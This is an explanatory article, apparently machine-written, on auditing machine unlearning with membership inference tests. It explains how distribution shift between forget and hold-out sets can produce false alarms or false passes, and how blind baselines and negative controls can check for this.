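# Unlearning evaluations and distribution shift: testing whether a removal audit measures what a model remembers

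## What a removal audit compares

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training records from a trained model without changing its other abilities. A removal audit checks whether the attempt worked. Some audits inspect the model's internal parameters, which outsiders often cannot access. Others examine only its responses to inputs, an approach that Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, call behavioural verification. A common audit of this kind compares the model's responses to records it should have unlearned with its responses to records it never trained on, and treats any difference as a sign that the model still remembers the first group.

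The demand for removal comes from privacy law and from copyright. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, and the EDPB, the EU's data protection board, described it in February 2026 as one of the regulation's most frequently exercised rights. Deleting a stored file doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report commissioned by the board, argued that developers must delete that influence too. The ICO, the British regulator, took a similar position in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* in December 2024. It said that where a model contains personal data, requests apply to the model itself, and that output filters may not be enough because they leave the data inside it. Copyright owners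 also want their works removed from models. AI firms now claim that they can remove music after training, but Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, presented this to musicians as an open question.

### The records and the models

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove 500 articles from a language model. These articles are the *forget set*, the training records that the model should have unlearned. The rest of the training data is the *retain set*, which the model may keep. For comparison, the auditor needs a *hold-out set* of records that the developer never used in training, such as 500 other articles from the same publisher.

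The *original model* is the one the developer trained on both the forget and retain sets. An unlearning procedure turns it into the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the reference for complete removal, since a model that never trained on the articles cannot remember them. *Residual memory* is any part of the unlearned model's response to an article that results from training on that article and remains after the unlearning procedure.

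Training is partly random. Two runs on the same data process it in a different order and end with different parameters, so a retrained model is only one of the models that retraining could produce. Xue and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a match between distributions, meaning that the procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Shrishak doubts, because of the same randomness, that unlearning should aim for a model indistinguishable from a retrained one, and adds that two models can have similar parameters even when their training data do not overlap. The second point is a strong objection to audits that compare parameters, but a weaker one to behavioural audits, which test whether the unlearned model responds to the forget set as retrained models typically would.

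Retraining is the surest way to remove a record and also the most expensive. Developers told the ICO that retraining was impractical or not technically feasible for generative models. A developer who plans ahead can divide the training data into shards, train a sub-model on each, and later retrain only the sub-model whose shard held the record. Most large models were not built that way, so developers turn to approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model, for example by training it further to make the forget set less probable. Approximate methods are cheap but carry no strong guarantee, so they most need an audit. The auditor usually has to work without a retrained model, because a developer who could afford to retrain would have little reason to use an approximate method.

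### How a test guesses membership

A *membership inference test* is a procedure that guesses from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. A record that was is a *member*; one that was not is a *non-member*. For a language model the simplest test starts from next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The auditor feeds in the record and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually follows. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, which Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, write for a sequence of N tokens in essentially this form:

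loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence that a record was among them. The test flags every record whose loss falls below a chosen threshold.

In a text of ten tokens, a model might give eight tokens a probability of 0.5 each, one a probability of 0.1, and one, perhaps an unusual surname, 0.02. The average loss per token, using natural logarithms, would be 1.18. If training on the text raised the probabilities of the two rare tokens to 0.3 and 0.2 and left the others unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.84. The drop is modest because eight of the ten tokens in the average keep the same probability.

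*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, a score that averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that a text from outside the training data tends to contain a few very improbable words, while a training text contains fewer of them. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. In the ten-token example, that leaves two tokens, and the score rises from −3.11 without training to −1.41 with it, a change five times as large as the change in loss. Newer scores have followed, but *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still compares its own method with both loss and Min-K% Prob.

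Both scores depend on how predictable the text is as well as on what the model remembers. A model can have a low loss on a weather report it never trained on, because the report uses stock phrases, and a high loss on a page of chemical names that it did train on. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as training data when it consists of common words. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the more general point that tests applying one threshold to every record cannot reliably tell a predictable text outside the training data from an unpredictable one inside it. Stronger tests correct for difficulty by using extra models, only some of which trained on the record. Shi and colleagues ruled that out for large language models, because an outsider seldom has suitable training data and the method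 would take too much computation. Without such a correction, the audit needs a hold-out set whose texts are as predictable as those in the forget set, so that predictability cancels out of the comparison.

### Grading the test by hand

*AUC*, short for area under the curve, is one measure of how well a test separates members from non-members. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, where higher scores indicate that membership is more likely. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

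In an example with five members and five non-members, the non-members have losses of 2.3, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4. A low loss suggests membership, so a member wins a comparison with a non-member when the member's loss is lower.

| Loss of the member | Non-members it beats |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5 of 5 |
| 2.2 | 5 of 5 |
| 2.4 | 4 of 5 |
| 2.7 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.1 | 1 of 5 |

The members win 18 of the 25 comparisons, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72.

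The other figure is *TPR at low FPR*, the share of members that the test catches (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a small fixed share of non-members (the false-positive rate). A threshold just below 2.3 flags no non-members and catches the members at 1.9 and 2.2, which gives a TPR of 40% at an FPR of zero. Moving the threshold to just below 2.6 wrongly flags one non-member and catches a third member, for a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 20%. No FPR between zero and 20% is possible, because there are only five non-members. To measure TPR at an FPR of 1%, the auditor needs at least a hundred non-members.

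The two figures can lead to very different conclusions about the same test. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) applied the loss test to a model that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time, which suggests a real leak. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members at all. Its success came from recognising non-members. The paper also describes the reverse case, a test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, so an auditor who reported only AUC would pass the model, even though the breach is complete for the people the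 test identifies.

### From membership to unlearning

A membership test can be used to test unlearning by treating the forget set as members and the hold-out set as non-members. The forget set should score higher in the original model, which was trained on it. After a successful removal, its scores should look like those of records outside the training data, and the AUC should fall to about 0.5.

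Suppose the five members in the table are the forget set and the five non-members are the hold-out set. Unlearning raises the forget-set losses to 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 and, for simplicity, leaves the hold-out losses unchanged. The forget-set record now has the lower loss in 13 of the 25 comparisons, an AUC of 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few records. A weaker procedure would leave the AUC nearer 0.72. An overly aggressive one might raise every forget-set loss above 3.4, and the AUC would then be 0. That is also a failure, because the model now assigns the records abnormally low probability, and an observer could still work out which ones the developer had tried to remove. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call these two failures under-unlearning and over-unlearning in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods.

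Shrishak argued that a membership test result near 50% is not a reliable sign of successful unlearning, because a well-built model may resist such tests from the start. The criticism is sound, so an AUC of 0.5 after unlearning is informative only if the same test, on the same records, gave a clearly higher figure for the original model. Otherwise the test may be too weak to detect memory of the records in either model.

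Shi and colleagues made an early attempt at such an audit without any hold-out set. They tested a version of the Llama 2 language model that other researchers had altered to unlearn the Harry Potter novels. They cut the first four books into about 1,000 passages and looked for those whose Min-K% score had hardly changed between the original and the unlearned model. They found 188 this way, and none when they used loss alone. When they gave the unlearned model the openings of these passages, some of its continuations closely followed the books. A score that has hardly changed makes a passage worth checking but does not by itself establish that the model remembers it, so the continuations were the stronger evidence.

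### The assumption that both sets are alike

Comparing a forget set with a hold-out set assumes that the two come from the same distribution. Except that the model trained on one of them, they must not differ systematically in date, topic, source, format or anything else that affects a score. Any such difference is a *distribution shift*, and the AUC then mixes its effect with the effect of training.

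In classic experiments, the assumption that members and non-members come from the same distribution held by design. Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which a challenger trains a model on a set drawn from some distribution, then flips a coin to decide whether to give an opponent a record from that set or a fresh one from the same distribution. The opponent has to say which it received. Their CIFAR-10 experiment followed this design, with half of the images (25,000) used for training and another 25,000 kept as non-members. A random split spreads easy and hard images over both halves, along with every other property, including those nobody thought to measure. The remaining differences are due to chance and shrink as the sets grow.

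Such a split is seldom available for large language models. Many developers do not disclose what they trained on. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*, Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data across the industry. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) points out that even well-known public training collections such as RedPajama, Dolma and LAION come without a designated test set. An outside auditor cannot make a fresh random split and train on half of it either, because a training run costs too much.

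Researchers have therefore assembled their comparison sets after the fact, taking likely members from sources that developers commonly use and likely non-members from material that appeared after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob, pairs old Wikipedia articles about events with articles about events from 2023 onwards, and *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses it as a representative benchmark. The dates make the membership labels trustworthy, but they also make the two sets so different that Das and colleagues, without consulting any model, could tell members from non-members in eight published data sets more accurately than the best model-based membership tests had.

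A developer auditing its own model avoids part of this problem because it knows the training data. Its forget set is still not a random sample, because it consists of whatever people ask the developer to remove. Shrishak notes that some people are more likely than others to request deletion, and that the likelihood of removal correlates with a record's category. In the publisher's case, the forget set is the 500 articles the developer collected. The articles left for a hold-out set may be missing from the training data for a reason, such as a later publication date or a paywall, and that reason can also affect their loss.

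## How a mismatch inflates or hides forgetting

Suppose the publisher's 500 articles are mostly short market reports, while the hold-out articles are long, paywalled features. A language model will predict the market reports more accurately even if it trained on neither group. We can use a simple model of the scores to calculate how this affects an audit.

### One gap with two causes

Give every record a score that rises with the likelihood of membership, such as its loss with the sign reversed. Assume that the scores in the forget set and in the hold-out set each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the two means, d, then has two parts:

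d = m + b

Here m is the part of the gap due to residual memory. The distribution shift, b, is the gap that would exist in a model trained on neither set. b is positive when the forget set is easier to predict and negative when it is harder. If unlearning lowers the scores below what they would have been without any training, m becomes negative.

To find the AUC, draw one record from each set and subtract the hold-out score from the forget-set score. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is d and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

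AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The auditor can estimate d from the scores, but not m and b separately. Collecting more records from the same two sources gives a sharper estimate of their sum and still doesn't separate them.

### False alarms and false passes

| Situation | m | b | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal, matched sets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
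| Complete removal, forget set easier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Complete removal, forget set harder | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| Original model, forget set harder | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Half the memory left, forget set harder | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Over-forgetting, forget set easier | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

When b = 0.5, complete removal gives an AUC of 0.64, the same as matched sets would give if the model still had a residual memory of 0.5. The audit therefore produces a *false alarm*, reporting a leak even though the developer has removed everything.

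Shifts can be much larger than that. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family on biomedical papers. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.51 with non-members from the official test set of the model's training collection. When they kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC rose to 0.79. In the formula, d rose from about 0.04 to 1.15. The model was the same, so the change in the hold-out set accounts for the increase.

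A *false pass* is the opposite error. With m = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the two terms cancel, the AUC is 0.50, and the model appears clean although it still remembers the forget set. Running the same test on the original model does not reveal the error. With m = 1 before unlearning and the same shift, the original model's AUC is 0.64, so the drop to 0.50 looks like complete success even though half of the memory remains. With matched sets, the AUC would have been 0.76 before unlearning and 0.64 after.

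A shift can also hide over-forgetting, as in the last row of the table. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, observed over-forgetting when a language model unlearned random strings it had memorised. Their attack did worst after two passes of unlearning. It improved from the third pass, and by the tenth it was as successful as before unlearning began, because the strings' losses had become large enough to identify them. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, where too much unlearning left many forgotten records with very low membership scores. With b = 0.5, some of that over-forgetting would look like a perfect result.

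The error becomes systematic if a developer uses the audit to decide when to stop unlearning. Stopping when the AUC reaches 0.50 means stopping when m = −b, so the developer unlearns too much if the shift is positive and too little if it is negative.

### Attacks that learn the shift

The calculation so far assumes a fixed rule in which a higher score indicates membership, but many audits train a classifier instead. Hayes and colleagues used one such design as their baseline. The auditor splits the forget set and the hold-out set in half, trains a classifier on one half of each to tell forget records from hold-out records by the unlearned model's outputs, and measures its accuracy on the remaining halves. Testing on fresh records guards against overfitting but not against a distribution shift between the forget and hold-out sets, because the same shift is present in the training and test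 halves, and whatever the classifier learns about it carries over to the test.

A classifier can also learn the direction of the comparison. After complete removal with b = −0.5, the fixed rule gives an AUC of 0.36, while a classifier learns that low scores indicate the forget set and gets 0.64. Simple threshold tests may do this too. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) fits both the threshold and the direction of the score on separate calibration records. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) measures how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction, which has a similar effect. Both choices are reasonable defences against over-forgetting, but they allow a shift of either sign to count as evidence of a leak.

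A classifier that uses several outputs can combine shifts that are individually small. Suppose a model has four independent outputs, each with unit variance and a shift of 0.25. Each output alone gives an AUC of only 0.57. The best linear combination has a standardized shift of √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, which gives an AUC of 0.64. An auditor who found each output acceptably close to chance would still get a false alarm from the classifier.

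### Sets that match on average

Two sets can have the same mean score and still differ in spread. Suppose the model remembers nothing and the mean scores are equal, but the standard deviation is 1 for the hold-out scores and 1.5 for the forget-set scores. The AUC is exactly 0.50. To flag only 1% of the hold-out set, the auditor sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the hold-out mean, and about 6% of the forget set scores above it. The TPR at an FPR of 1% is therefore about six times the chance level.

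A narrower forget set has the opposite effect. With a standard deviation of 0.75 and a real residual memory of 0.5, the AUC is 0.66, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% is only 0.7%. This is below the 1% expected by chance, so an auditor who looked only at this figure would pass the model. With equal spreads, the same memory would give a TPR of 3.4%.

Das and colleagues found such a difference in LAION-MI, a benchmark of images with captions. Its creators had selected members and non-members that were hard to tell apart on average. But they had machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, and a small share of the members' captions contained characters that the translation software rarely or never produced. Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1% by looking only for short character sequences typical of members. The best published attack that used the model identified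 2.5%. Such differences distort an audit only to the extent that they change the model's scores, but rare characters can change a loss.

### Topic suppression mistaken for record removal

Unlearning can itself create a shift. Suppose all 500 articles concern one court case. A procedure that makes them less probable may make every article about the case less probable, including articles the model has never seen. Call this drop in the score t. If the hold-out set consists of sports reports, which the procedure leaves alone, the gap becomes

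d = m + b − t

With m = 0.5, b = 0 and t = 0.5, the AUC is 0.50, which the audit counts as complete removal. A hold-out set of unseen articles about the same case would also lose t, so the drop would cancel and the AUC would be 0.64. The off-topic comparison makes *topic suppression*, a general loss of ability on a subject, look like the removal of particular records.

Hayes and colleagues came close to observing t directly. In a variant of their random-string experiment, they stopped unlearning each string once its probability had fallen far enough. Many strings kept becoming less probable anyway. They thought this was probably because the model was learning to assign a large loss to any random string.

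Unlearning can also spill over from one fact to related facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used six methods to make a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster, then asked questions about the shuttle itself that avoided the disaster. The original model answered 44% of these questions correctly, and the unlearned models answered between 0 and 16% correctly. On more distant topics, the original model scored 48%, and five of the six unlearned models still scored at least 34%. The damage depended partly on the data used for unlearning. When the training set had more carefully chosen neighbouring questions to retain, five of the six methods preserved more of the other knowledge overall. These experiments tested facts the model already knew, so they are evidence that spillover occurs but don't measure how it affects the loss on unseen articles.

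Forgetting does not always spread this far. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, found that a novel could count as successfully unlearned by standard measures that showed no notable change on fan fiction derived from it. They also generated text that was related in content to various forget sets but deliberately distant from them in a numerical representation of meaning. In 61.1% of their scenarios, the measures gave clearly different results on the forget set and the generated text, mostly indicating less forgetting on the generated text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports a stronger sign of forgetting on the targeted question-and-answer pairs than on related ones. The size of t evidently varies with the method and with how close the other text is, so an auditor cannot assume a value for it and needs unseen records on the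 same topic.

Research on image classifiers often tests memory of individual records separately from memory of a whole class. For individual records, *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (2023) compares training images of a forgotten class with unseen images of the same class, and finds that their losses largely overlap. For the whole class, it compares the forgotten class with a class the model never trained on, and finds that the losses differ slightly. *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) compares validation and test images from the forgotten class with those from a class left out of training. Since the model trained on none of these images, the result cannot reveal memory of a particular training image. The test is valid for class removal but not for an erasure request about a single photograph.

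*UNO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, shows how comparing images from different classes can undermine a loss test. When the test compared training and validation images within a class, the AUC was near 0.5 for both the original and unlearned models, so this test had little memory to detect even before unlearning. A second version treated a retained class as members and the forgotten class as non-members. For some models, this broke the assumption that lower loss indicates membership, because the classes' losses differed for reasons other than membership.

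### When retraining does not score 0.50

If b is not zero, even a retrained model should score above or below 0.50. Guo and Cao (2026) give an example in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, which studies unlearning with a mathematical bound on how far the result can be from retraining. They argue that real deletion requests cluster by user or topic. Removing such a cluster changes the mix of the remaining data. They warn that a high AUC in a classic membership test may then reflect either true forgetting or "spurious drift" caused by the shift. A high AUC can indicate forgetting if the test compares the forget set with data the model keeps, because forgetting makes the two easier to tell apart. Guo and Cao therefore compare the forget set with unseen data and count results closer to 50% as stronger unlearning.

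That comparison doesn't remove the problem. In Guo and Cao's experiments on CIFAR-10, with deletions concentrated in selected classes, the attack scored about 56% on retrained models, 53.3% on a model unlearned with an earlier method, and 54.4% on one unlearned with their own. If closer to 50% is better, both approximate methods beat retraining, and the earlier one beat theirs. Guo and Cao attribute the higher figure for retraining to the changed data distribution. They also report each method's distance from its retrained model, and by that measure their method is better, at 1.4 points against 2.7 for the earlier one. The paper describes the figures as accuracy in one place and AUC in another. Read as AUCs, 56% and 53.3% correspond to gaps of 0.21 and 0.12, so if b was the same in both models, the earlier method had slightly over-forgotten, with m at about −0.10. Differences this small could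 also be partly due to chance.

A random split reduces the problem but does not guarantee that retraining scores best. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, divided CIFAR-10 at random and trained some classifiers with heavy noise to protect privacy. For those classifiers, retraining had an AUC of 0.521, farther from 0.5 than the 0.512 of an approximate method called SalUn. Without the noise, retraining was clearly the closest to 0.5. Tu and colleagues warn that subtracting the retrained model's score as a correction can produce pathological results.

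### What the simple model leaves out

The AUC formula can hold even when the scores are not normal, because AUC depends only on how they rank. It holds whenever the same order-preserving rescaling makes both sets of scores normal with equal spread. If the spreads differ, the square root of the sum of the two variances replaces √2. TPR at low FPR is more sensitive to the normality assumption because it depends on the shape of the extreme tail.

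Treating b as a fixed property of the two sets is a more serious simplification. Duan and colleagues compared older Wikipedia articles with articles written after the training data ended. On these same two sets, between their smallest and largest models, the AUC of the plain loss test rose from 0.64 to 0.68, while the AUC of a test that subtracts a second model's loss rose from 0.60 to 0.80. Greater memorization in larger models explains only part of the second test's rise, because its AUC went from 0.52 to 0.58 when the non-members came from the same period as the members. An estimate of b from one model or test therefore cannot be used directly to correct another.

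The model also gives every record the same residual memory. Suppose instead that b = 0 and that unlearning leaves half of the forget set at m = 1 and pushes the other half to m = −1. The AUCs for the two halves are 0.76 and 0.24, which average 0.50, although unlearning has failed on every record. Hayes and colleagues found uneven results of this kind in practice. They drew both sets from a single class of CIFAR-10 images, and their baseline attack was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods. An attack fitted separately to each image beat guessing by two to three times as much, and every method they tested made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning.

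## Test the comparison sets without the model

A model's scores reflect both residual memory and distribution shift, but an auditor can check for the shift using the records alone. A *blind baseline* is a classifier for separating the forget set from the hold-out set using only the records' attributes, such as their words, length or file format. It never queries the model, so its performance can't depend on what the model remembers. If the two sets come from the same distribution, its AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means the sets differ in ways a membership test might also pick up.

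For any attribute, the auditor labels each record by its set, puts some records aside, trains the classifier on the rest and then scores the records put aside. The auditor compares the resulting AUC and TPR at low FPR with those of the membership test. It is best to do this before querying the model, while nobody yet knows which hold-out set would favour the developer. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, require a blind test before auditing whether a model has trained on benchmark questions. Their blind AUC was about 0.95 when the two groups came from different collections of text, and between 0.48 and 0.54 when they split a single collection at random.

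### Three classifiers for text

Das and colleagues used three techniques. *Date detection* extracts every date in a text with a simple pattern search. A text rarely mentions a specific date later than when it was written, so the technique labels a record as a member if all its dates fall before some threshold. It fails when a recent text mentions only dates from the distant past, as a new article on the First World War might.

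A *bag-of-words* classifier predicts membership from the words a text contains, ignoring their order. It can always find word combinations that happen to occur only in the members it trained on, so Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%. Because some of their datasets were small, they combined the results over a ten-fold cross-validation, which rotates the records between training and testing.

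*Greedy selection* looks for rare phrases. On part of the data, it takes every sequence of one to five words and divides the share of members that contain it by the share of non-members that do. This is the TPR-to-FPR ratio of a rule that flags every text with that sequence. It picks the sequence with the highest ratio, repeats the search to add more, and then flags any record in the rest of the data that contains at least one of them. Suppose a tag line appears in 6% of the publisher's forget set and 0.1% of its hold-out set. Flagging texts by that line alone gives an AUC of only 0.53 but catches 6% of the forget set at an FPR of 0.1%.

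With these techniques, Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight of their datasets. On WikiMIA, the blind TPR was 94.7%, against 43.2% for the best reported attack, while on three other datasets the difference was under one percentage point. Differences that small give little basis for ranking the two methods, but they do mean that the reported attack's success can be explained without assuming that the model remembers the data.

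If a bag-of-words classifier can predict the labels from the records alone, a high AUC from an attack such as Min-K% Prob is no longer good evidence of memory. The classifier has an advantage over the attack because it learns from labelled examples, whereas the attack applies a fixed rule to the model's outputs. That advantage matters when judging how good the attack is, but not when judging the dataset.

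Meeus and colleagues specify a classifier that an auditor can copy. It is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that vote, each with a maximum depth of 2 and at least 10 records in every leaf. The features are counts of the words that appear in at least 5% of the training documents. They train on 80% of the documents, test on the remaining 20%, and average over five runs with equal numbers of members and non-members. On random splits of text from seven sources, the classifier's AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.55, so it rarely finds a difference where none exists. The 5% cut-off excludes the rare phrases that greedy selection finds, which is a reason to run both methods.

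Meeus and colleagues also list the words that contribute most to the classifier's decisions on BookMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from 512-token excerpts. Its members come from books that GPT-3 had memorised, and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. The classifier's AUC was 0.94, and the most predictive words included "didn", "wasn" and "hadn", which are contractions cut off at the apostrophe. Meeus and colleagues attribute this to a change in formatting, such as "did not" in place of "didn't". An auditor who finds a difference like this can sometimes remove it before testing the model.

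### Attributes other than words

Besides the words in the publisher's articles, an auditor could record each article's length, section, author, paywall status, file format and number of links, then train a classifier on each group of attributes and another on all of them together.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, show how much a text-only check can miss. They tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo, two models that take in sound and text and reply in text. The official training and test splits of eight public datasets served as members and non-members. Dong and colleagues built three blind baselines with logistic regression. The metadata baseline used duration, file size and counts of words and characters. The text baseline used words and word pairs, and the acoustic baseline used properties of the sound such as pitch, energy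 and spectrum. Six of the eight datasets gave these AUCs for Audio Flamingo 3:

| Dataset | Attack using the model | Metadata only | Text only | Acoustic features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
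| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |

On LibriSpeech, which consists of people reading aloud, the attack reaches an AUC of 0.938. Acoustic features reach 0.998 without the model, so the attack's score isn't good evidence of a serious leak. An auditor who checked only the transcripts would have found an AUC of 0.611 and could have missed this problem. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, the attack and all three baselines are near chance.

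A high blind AUC does not measure how much the shift has inflated the attack's score. On the same LibriSpeech recordings, the attack on Music Flamingo scored only 0.709. Dong and colleagues therefore also correlate the blind scores with the attack's scores, and treat a high blind AUC and a clear positive correlation together as strong evidence of confounding. For LibriSpeech's acoustic features, the correlation was 0.78 with Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.34 with Music Flamingo.

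That diagnostic can mislead if it pools members and non-members, because any two scores that track membership will then correlate. Suppose a blind score and a score that measures only memory each separate two equally sized groups by two standard deviations (an AUC of 0.92), and the scores are unrelated within each group. Their pooled correlation is still 0.5. Correlating the scores among non-members alone avoids this problem because membership doesn't vary within that group.

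Dong and colleagues also classed VoxPopuli as relatively clean, despite its acoustic AUC of 0.667. When they replaced its recordings with silence, noise or synthetic speech, the attack's score on Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 0.620 to between 0.48 and 0.54. They concluded that the model remembers particular voices together with particular words. But replacing the recordings also removes any acoustic difference between the splits, so a distribution shift could produce the same fall.

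Simple features can also separate member images from non-members. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) gave a small classifier standard descriptions of local shapes, textures and frequencies. On the Flickr part of VL-MIA, a benchmark for models that process images and text, the classifier's AUC was 0.991, against 0.942 for the best reported attack. The members there are photographs from a well-known training dataset, and the non-members are newer photographs from Flickr.

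### Pairs with the same membership status

A blind baseline can show that two sets differ, but not that a particular membership test responds to the difference. To test that, the auditor needs a *negative control*, a comparison in which the effect under study is absent, so any positive result must have another cause. In a removal audit, the auditor runs the membership test on two groups that were either both in the model's training data or both absent from it. A test that measures only membership should then give an AUC of 0.5.

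In one such comparison, Dong and colleagues used training recordings from two datasets, Clotho, a collection of captioned sounds, and SPGISpeech. The attack separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.0 although every recording was a member, so it can act as a dataset classifier. This result does not measure the error within either dataset, because everyday sounds and recorded speech differ far more than two splits of the same collection.

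Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, built two controls from VL-MIA, one containing only training images and the other only images that the models had never trained on (recent Flickr photographs and pictures generated by DALL-E). On the unseen images, an attack that measures how concentrated the model's predictions are had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.91 across four models. Memory of the images cannot explain these scores. The result also answers the objection that blind classifiers exploit a shift only because they train on labels, since this attack does not train on labels.

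Controls made of non-members are easier to interpret than controls made of members. The model may have seen one group of training records more often or later in training than another, so a real difference in memory could separate them. The publisher's auditor could therefore use the hold-out set alone, treating its market reports as mock members and its long features as mock non-members. The distance of the AUC above 0.5 would then indicate how strongly the score responds to article type. The control is useful only if the two groups differ in the same way as the forget and hold-out sets do.

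Randomly splitting the non-members shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, audit models that make predictions from tables of data. They split the known non-member datasets at random into halves and measure how well each feature separates the halves. They keep a feature only if it separates the suspect datasets from the known non-members by more than the 95th percentile of that baseline. This filters out noise, but a feature that reflects a systematic difference in subject or format would still pass.

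### How a blind baseline can mislead

A baseline can exaggerate a shift if related records appear in both its training and test sets. For example, excerpts from one novel share character names, so a classifier trained on some of them can recognise the others by those names without learning anything general about members. Das and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.914 on BookMIA, which fell to 0.803 when they repeated the experiment so that no author appeared in both sets.

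That is still far above chance, so BookMIA remains a poor basis for an audit. The score is also below the 0.880 that Min-K% Prob achieved on GPT-3, so on this dataset the claim to have beaten the best attack holds only with the looser split. Min-K% Prob uses a fixed formula and gains nothing from repeated names. An auditor should keep all excerpts from one book or author, or all versions of one article, in the same fold, and choose words and thresholds using only the training folds. A membership test that is itself a trained classifier needs the same folds.

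The opposite error is to take a result near 0.5 as proof that the sets match. The DALL-E part of VL-MIA pairs training images with images that DALL-E generated from the same captions. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) obtained an AUC of 0.729 with a logistic regression on the output of a general-purpose image encoder. Zhu and colleagues obtained 0.874 by training a small image classifier, and Emelyanov and colleagues obtained 0.999 with simple shape and texture features. A plausible reason is that shared captions make the images alike in content but leave differences in fine texture, which some classifiers capture better than others.

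Filtering the records can make an existing classifier useless without removing the shift. *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reports a bag-of-words AUC of 0.91 on 100,000 Java files. Jónsson then kept only the files that were hard for the classifier to place. On these, the old classifier scored 0.52, but a newly trained one scored 0.67. The auditor therefore has to retrain the baseline after any change to the comparison sets.

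In a small set, an AUC may fail to differ significantly from 0.5 only because there are too few records. Shihab and colleagues therefore require the upper confidence limit of the blind AUC to be no higher than 0.55. This rule excluded one of their random splits, which had an upper limit of 0.579. It would also exclude two of the three parts of the benchmark that Miyamoto and colleagues built to replace VL-MIA, because their blind AUCs were 0.554 and 0.583. Miyamoto and colleagues describe these AUCs as around 0.5, although their own test found that both differed significantly from 0.5. A set that passes has been tested only with the classifier and attributes that the auditor tried.

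### Why beating the baseline is not enough

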